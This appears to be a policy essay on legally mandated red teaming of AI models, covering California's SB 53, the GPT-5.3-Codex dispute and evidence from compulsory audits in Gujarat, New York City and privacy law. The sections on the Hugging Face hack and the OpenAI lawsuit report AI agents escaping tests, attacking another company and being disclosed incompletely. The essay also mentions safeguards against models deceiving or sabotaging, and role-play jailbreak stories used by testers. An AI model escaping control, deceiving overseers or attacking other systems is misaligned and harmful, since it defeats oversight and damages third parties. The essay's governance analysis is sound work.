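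A company can also lower its promises later. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the minimum SB 53 requires as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it, "changing it as needed". On his reading, a company may still drop a promise, as Anthropic did with one safety guarantee, as long as it is open about the change. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a 2024 prediction by the analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such plans once they became inconvenient, because the investors behind expensive training runs wouldn't tolerate the cost.

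SB 53 may not cover everything a company has promised. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a framework written for it, separate from the safety policy the company had maintained for years. Keeping two documents may be sensible, since a voluntary policy can include hopes and research plans that would be awkward as legal duties. But a company could also limit the legal document to modest promises and put more ambitious ones only in its voluntary policy.

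Critics of SB 53 object most to its lack of verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague agreement. It concludes that SB 53 produces "disclosure of intent", but catastrophic risks call for verified compliance.

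Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the law more credit, arguing that yearly reviews, quarterly summaries and incident reports keep a company accountable to the state in a way that a single certificate would not. This is a fair point about one kind of checkbox compliance, in which a company runs a test once and then cites it for years. It is weaker against the hypothetical developer's second draft, because a company can review a vague promise every year and find each time that it has kept it.

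For testers whose contracts limit what they can disclose, the whistleblower rules may matter more than the reporting duties. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 bars developers from using rules or policies to stop covered employees from reporting activities they reasonably believe endanger public health or safety. An engineer who knew the company had skipped its promised ten days could therefore go to the attorney general, but a toxicologist on a two-week contract might not count as a covered employee.

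*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state gains the power to check. The report says California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail a framework must include, and it urges the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate. If California accepts general wording at the start, companies will have little reason to be more precise.

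Illinois's audits would probably catch a company that skipped the ten days in the first draft, but if auditors could check a company only against its own plan, they would have to pass the second draft.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect and concerned the wording of OpenAI's own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these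 safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and had explained its reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy but said it had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

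The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the documents.

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI could have avoided the violation by editing one sentence in its framework before the release, without changing the model, the tests or the safeguards. This is a serious weakness in a law that binds companies to their own plans.

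But the framework was at least specific enough for an outsider to compare with the company's conduct, and OpenAI had to defend its reading in public while facing possible fines of millions of dollars. Nobody could have brought a similar charge under the 2023 commitments, which had no such trigger and no penalty. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

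### A hack outside the incident rule

OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, but SB 53 did not require a report. According to the state, the hack did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The definition of a critical safety incident probably explains why. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) summarizes the categories, most of which require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only "outside of testing" and only if this significantly increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack caused no deaths and began inside a test. The testing exclusion makes sense for ordinary red teaming, in which testers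 want the model to misbehave and would otherwise have to report every success, but it works badly when the model leaves the test and attacks another company.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed. Meanwhile, the state turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

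Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims are based on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Neither Xinhua's account nor Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, so 400 violations would cost a defendant as much as one maximum penalty under SB 53. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more.

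The complaint alleges that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 cases of agents escaping its control during tests, but admitted more than 80 to investigators. The allegation has not been tested at trial, and the two figures may use different definitions of an incident. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack and strengthened its safeguards.

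If the figures hold up, they are the best evidence so far that companies disclose more when the law compels them to. But the information came from an investigation backed by a subpoena, not from SB 53's requirement to publish a plan. An investigator can ask about something the company left out of its framework.

### Europe's unpublished record

The EU's adversarial-testing duty has applied since August 2025, longer than any of the state laws, but outsiders know less about how companies have met it. The Code of Practice lets signatories keep most of their Model Reports from the public, so researchers repeating the White House scoring exercise for the Code would lack the most important documents. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Some researchers scored developers against the European Parliament's version of the AI Act in 2023, before the Act passed and the Code existed.

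The few public signs of what companies have done, such as the list of signatories and the AI Office's requests for information about escaped agents, concern cooperation more than testing. They don't show whether a company now gives its testers 20 days instead of five. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), governments increasingly agree on the broad outline of AI rules but still disagree on key definitions and on which companies and models to cover. A test that satisfies one law can therefore be irrelevant to another, which makes it harder to compare jurisdictions.

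### What changed besides the law

The records under the voluntary commitments and the binding laws can't be compared directly. The voluntary record consists of 480 scores for 16 companies at one date. Under the binding laws, there is an unresolved accusation, a lawsuit under other statutes and European files that the public can't read. There is no later score to compare with the 35 percent for red teaming.

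Many of the documents that SB 53 now requires existed before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the first safety frameworks to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one, and four more joined later, but METR counted only 12 published frameworks. A legal duty would presumably lead more of the companies it covers to publish. It would have less effect on the 12 that had already published, since their frameworks could serve as the legally required ones with little change.

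Models also became far more capable between 2024 and 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach its risk category, which would have called for more testing under the company's own policy even without a statute. The July 2026 hacks then gave every developer a reason to examine its test environments. A company that tests more carefully now than it did in 2024 might be responding to EU law, California law, its customers or fear of its own models.

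Some developers go beyond what any of these laws demands. Anthropic, for example, showed METR its private files, which SB 53 did not require. But by the end of 2024, six of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing that earned credit for red teaming. A mandate might change these companies most. However, most state duties begin at $500 million in revenue and 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's testing duty covers only systemic-risk models, so a developer with smaller models can be exempt from all of them.

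## What compulsory audits did in other fields

Nobody has yet compared how AI companies tested their models before and after testing became a legal requirement, so supporters and critics of mandates both argue from older requirements in other fields. Critics often cite compulsory penetration testing in computer security, but researchers have also studied required audits and plans in pollution control, hiring and privacy. Their results differ a good deal, depending on how each requirement worked.

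### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state pollution regulator. The system has safeguards on paper. Auditors need technical degrees, must be recertified every two years, may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

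Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether auditors would report more honestly if factories no longer chose and paid them. The two-year experiment covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system with four changes:

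- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

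The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had the colleges recheck a sample of these factories too, without telling the auditors.

Audit reports under the old system were mostly false about fine particles, a common air pollutant from factory boilers. Auditors reported that 93 percent of the factories were within the legal limit, but the rechecks found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors had probably never taken the measurements.

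Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from roughly 29 in every 100 readings to 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the central fund paid them. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the experiment.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. But nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues found in the regulator's files a likely reason why the dirtiest factories cut pollution most. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the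 factory's power over 70 percent of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent of cases, so a factory slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not assigned it at random.

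This is good evidence about conflicts of interest in AI audits. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, and AI developers usually choose their outside testers too. Gujarat already had certification, limits on how long an auditor could keep a client, and the threat of disbarment, all of which resemble protections in proposals for AI auditors, but auditors still falsified their reports. A regulator could also have reason to suspect an audit before reading the report if the developer paid far less for it than the auditors' time alone should cost.

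Rechecking carries over less completely to red-teaming. Two competent laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar figures, so a large gap is evidence against the auditor. Likewise, if the invented developer's file recorded that the school nurse's story had worked once in twenty attempts, and a government tester using the same story on the same model got fourteen dangerous answers out of twenty, the file would look false. But if a second tester thinks of the crime novelist's story and the first didn't, that doesn't show the first was dishonest, or even careless.

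Many Gujarat auditors lied about measurements they could easily have made, whereas a company that practices checkbox compliance truthfully reports a weak effort. To detect weak effort, the second team would have to try its own attacks, and the regulator would have to notice that this team regularly found much more than the first. Random assignment would also be harder, because few organizations can yet test an advanced AI model well, while Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year.

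### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer in subject to AI red teaming, and its results were much worse. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion have had to hire an independent auditor every year, post the audit results online and notify candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool gives a favorable result to people of each sex and racial group. If it advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. By a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer with a low one to change anything. An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

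In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. They drew the sample largely from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of jobs.

The low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might consider itself exempt, might still be looking for an auditor,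 or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, where outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that replied when they wrote to ask, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers did post looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would not meet that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with low ratios for two groups and later removed it, but the researchers could not establish why.

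Hiding a bad audit may have been cheaper for an employer than publishing it. The fine for a single violation could reach about $547,500 over a year at the maximum daily rate, but rejected applicants or federal officials could use a published ratio of 0.7 to help bring a discrimination case that cost far more. The law required employers to collect this evidence but gave them no legal protection for publishing it.

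City officials did little to find the missing or faulty audits. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller published a review that called the first two years of the law's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

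The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), it now has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner who is known for aggressive enforcement and whose priorities include algorithmic decision-making. Studies from the law's first years therefore cover a period when almost nobody enforced it, and stricter enforcement might produce different results.

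Even without enforcement, the law changed some behavior. Columbia News Service reported in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some employers had stopped using the tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for New York jobs. This might reduce bias from software, but nobody knows whether the people who took over the screening were any fairer.

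An AI developer can similarly decide for itself that a duty doesn't apply. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it judges whether a new model is "similarly safe" to an old one, and under the 2023 White House commitments it could judge whether its model surpassed the frontier. Outsiders then face the same uncertainty, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored those commitments. The developer also has the same temptation to hide a bad result, because a published red-team report could help somebody sue it.

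The comparison is weaker in two respects. Local Law 144 applies to a large and unknown number of employers, most of which lease their software and know little about how it works. The strictest AI laws apply to a few developers that built the models themselves. A regulator can list those developers and ask each one for its report, so a missing report is much easier to interpret. The city's audit is also a fixed calculation, so an employer can't do it half-heartedly, as a developer can with red-teaming. New York's law went wrong even though its test was easy to specify.

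### How paperwork comes to count as obedience

A New York employer could satisfy Local Law 144 by posting a table of ratios, without changing how it hires. Legal sociologists call this symbolic compliance, meaning policies and paperwork that signal obedience to a law without changing conduct. Lauren Edelman developed the theory by studying employment law. In *Working Law* (2016), she explains how courts can come to accept such paperwork as proof of obedience.

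The process starts with a vague duty, such as the one in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do to comply. To show good faith, employers wrote antidiscrimination policies, set up complaint procedures and trained their managers. Personnel specialists and lawyers, who benefited professionally from these measures, recommended them to other employers as protection against lawsuits. Once most large employers had adopted them, an employer looked fair if it had a complaint procedure and careless if it did not.

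Judges gradually adopted that view. Some treated the existence of a policy as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the policy worked. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", because the organizations a law regulates end up shaping what it means.

Edelman and four colleagues tested this last step in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' policies and procedures. Deference was most likely when the workers who sued had little power, and when the judge had to rule on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave such procedures formal weight. An employer can now defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment,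 and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

The court opinions show what judges accepted, but not how many employers with good policies still discriminated. A well-run complaint office can help workers, but Edelman objects that courts often fail to distinguish it from a badly run one. She doesn't claim that all such policies are empty.

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. Companies respond to broad duties with privacy policies, impact assessments, training records and outside reviews, and a growing industry sells them tools to produce the documents. The people who do this work tend to treat privacy as a legal risk to the company, so producing a file that would satisfy a regulator can seem like the goal. Waldman fears that regulators and judges will accept the file while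 the company's products collect as much personal data as before. His evidence is mainly qualitative, so it is better for showing how this can happen than for showing how often it does.

A duty of "adequate" red teaming would have most of the features that Edelman describes. The wording is vague, a profession of evaluators and compliance lawyers is forming around it, and nobody can directly observe how hard a tester tried. If most large developers adopted the same 20-day routine, a judge might come to treat the routine as reasonable care, even after attackers learned to get around it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could raise the question of whether such routines count as reasonable care early, since the company has cited its published reports and stronger safeguards in its defense.

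But an expert can put the nurse's question to a chatbot again, provided the developer has kept that version of the model and must give access to it. Courts and regulators lack this option in most discrimination cases, because they can't rerun a promotion decision from three years ago with a worker of a different race. The European Commission already has the power to run such tests on AI models. If it uses that power, a company's file will be only part of the evidence, and symbolic compliance will be harder to sustain than it was in employment law.

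### Planning duties that changed conduct

The best-known evidence that compulsory audits can lead to more than checkbox compliance comes from pollution-prevention planning laws, which several American states adopted around 1990. A typical law required a factory to study how it used toxic chemicals and write a plan for using or releasing less. In some states, including Massachusetts, the factory did not have to carry out the plan, which seemed to invite checkbox compliance.

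*Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Lori Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without laws requiring factories to plan how to reduce pollution. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases more than similar factories elsewhere (the estimated effect was roughly 30 percent) and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. The effect seems to have faded after about six years. A plausible explanation is that factories found easy savings, such as wasted solvent, when they wrote their first plans and had fewer left to find later.

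The states did not adopt these laws at random, so their factories might have improved faster for other reasons. The figures also came from the factories' own reports to a federal register. Wright and colleagues cite research that found false data in such reports. A factory that falls below the reporting threshold can also disappear from the register while still polluting. Bennear later showed that these disappearances could explain a sizable part of the apparent improvement in Massachusetts.

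Even so, the study is strong evidence that compulsory paperwork can change conduct. A developer that has to write down which dangers it will test for, and who will test for them, might notice that it has nobody who knows about poisons, though it might not then hire a toxicologist. The planning laws probably worked partly because wasting less solvent served the public and also saved the factory money. The interests of the public and the developer also align on some red-team findings, but not on the most expensive ones, such as a dangerous flaw that may delay a release.

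Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a fairly hopeful conclusion about privacy law in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), for which they interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. The officers said that their work went beyond following specific rules to protecting what customers reasonably expected, and that they took part in decisions about new products, even though American privacy law looked weak and patchy on paper.

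The officers attributed much of their influence to two outside pressures. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices, a phrase vague enough that no company could be sure a completed checklist would protect it. State laws also required companies to tell customers when their personal data had leaked, so executives knew that a failure would be public and embarrassing. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the interviews to Germany, Spain, France and the United Kingdom. They found that privacy officers had the most influence in the United States and Germany, two countries with very different laws.

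These interviews are selective evidence, because Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately sought out leading privacy officers, who had reason to describe their own work favorably. Waldman therefore interviewed people lower in the hierarchy, including engineers and product managers, for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). Many of them defined privacy narrowly or hardly considered it when designing products. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chief privacy officer can sincerely set a high standard that never reaches the people who write the code.

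The same gap could exist at an AI company. Its head of safety might truthfully tell a regulator that the company takes red teaming very seriously, while two engineers are running 200 stock prompts. An inspector would have to speak to the engineers to find out how the testing is done in practice.

Bamberger and Mulligan's work also suggests that vague rules don't always lead to checkbox compliance. The employers Edelman studied turned a vague duty into a set of documents that courts accepted. But the privacy officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study used a vague duty to win arguments inside their companies, because an active regulator might reject the documents. If both accounts are right, the word "adequate" in a testing law could have either effect, depending largely on whether anyone with authority ever told a company that its testing was inadequate.

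### Who pays, who rechecks, who sees the results and what follows

Gujarat's two systems and New York's law differ on four points that a drafter of an AI testing duty could control.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor | The factory | Researchers assigned the auditor; a central fund paid | The employer |
| Who rechecked the work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, at random and unannounced | The city, rarely and badly |
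| Who received the results | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | The public, if the employer decided the law applied and posted them |
| What followed a bad result | Penalties, mostly for the worst polluters | The same penalties, with more accurate reports | Nothing under this law, but a possible lawsuit under others |
| Outcome | Widespread false reports | Far fewer false reports and less pollution | Few audits posted, nearly all favorable |

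How auditors are paid probably matters most when they could easily tell the truth but have a financial reason not to. AI developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose the testers and set a fee that covered the work. This would remove testers' incentive to be deliberately unimaginative in the hope of another contract, though it wouldn't make an unimaginative tester inventive.

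Even infrequent rechecks can worry a company. If a regulator retested one release in five, chosen at random, a company with ten releases would have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of facing at least one retest. The company could not predict which release would be retested, so it would have to take all ten seriously. The comptroller's review also shows that the rechecker needs skill as well as authority, since city staff looked at the same 32 companies' audits and missed nearly all the problems the review found.

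The evidence doesn't support simply requiring more audit results to be published. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the factory and to a regulator that could cut off the factory's electricity, and pollution fell even though the reports weren't posted publicly. New York required public posting, which gave employers with bad results good reason to withhold them. Privacy officers gained influence from laws that made companies disclose actual leaks, which are harder to define away than a disappointing audit. For red teaming, this favors sending full results to a regulator and publishing at least the facts an outsider needs to spot a missing or weak test, such as who tested which version and for how long. Wright and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, which would also make gaps easier to see.

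The consequences of a bad result determined what regulated companies improved. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme pollution, and only the most extreme polluters clearly cleaned up. Wright and colleagues propose that New York set a minimum impact ratio, so that a bad audit has consequences. A minimum score would be risky for red teaming, because a developer can raise its score by testing less. A law could instead penalize the developer for hiding a dangerous flaw, leaving it unrepaired, or failing a surprise retest on a flaw it claimed to have fixed. The developer in the invented example would then have a reason to want the toxicologist to report any dangerous flaws before the regulator's testers arrived.
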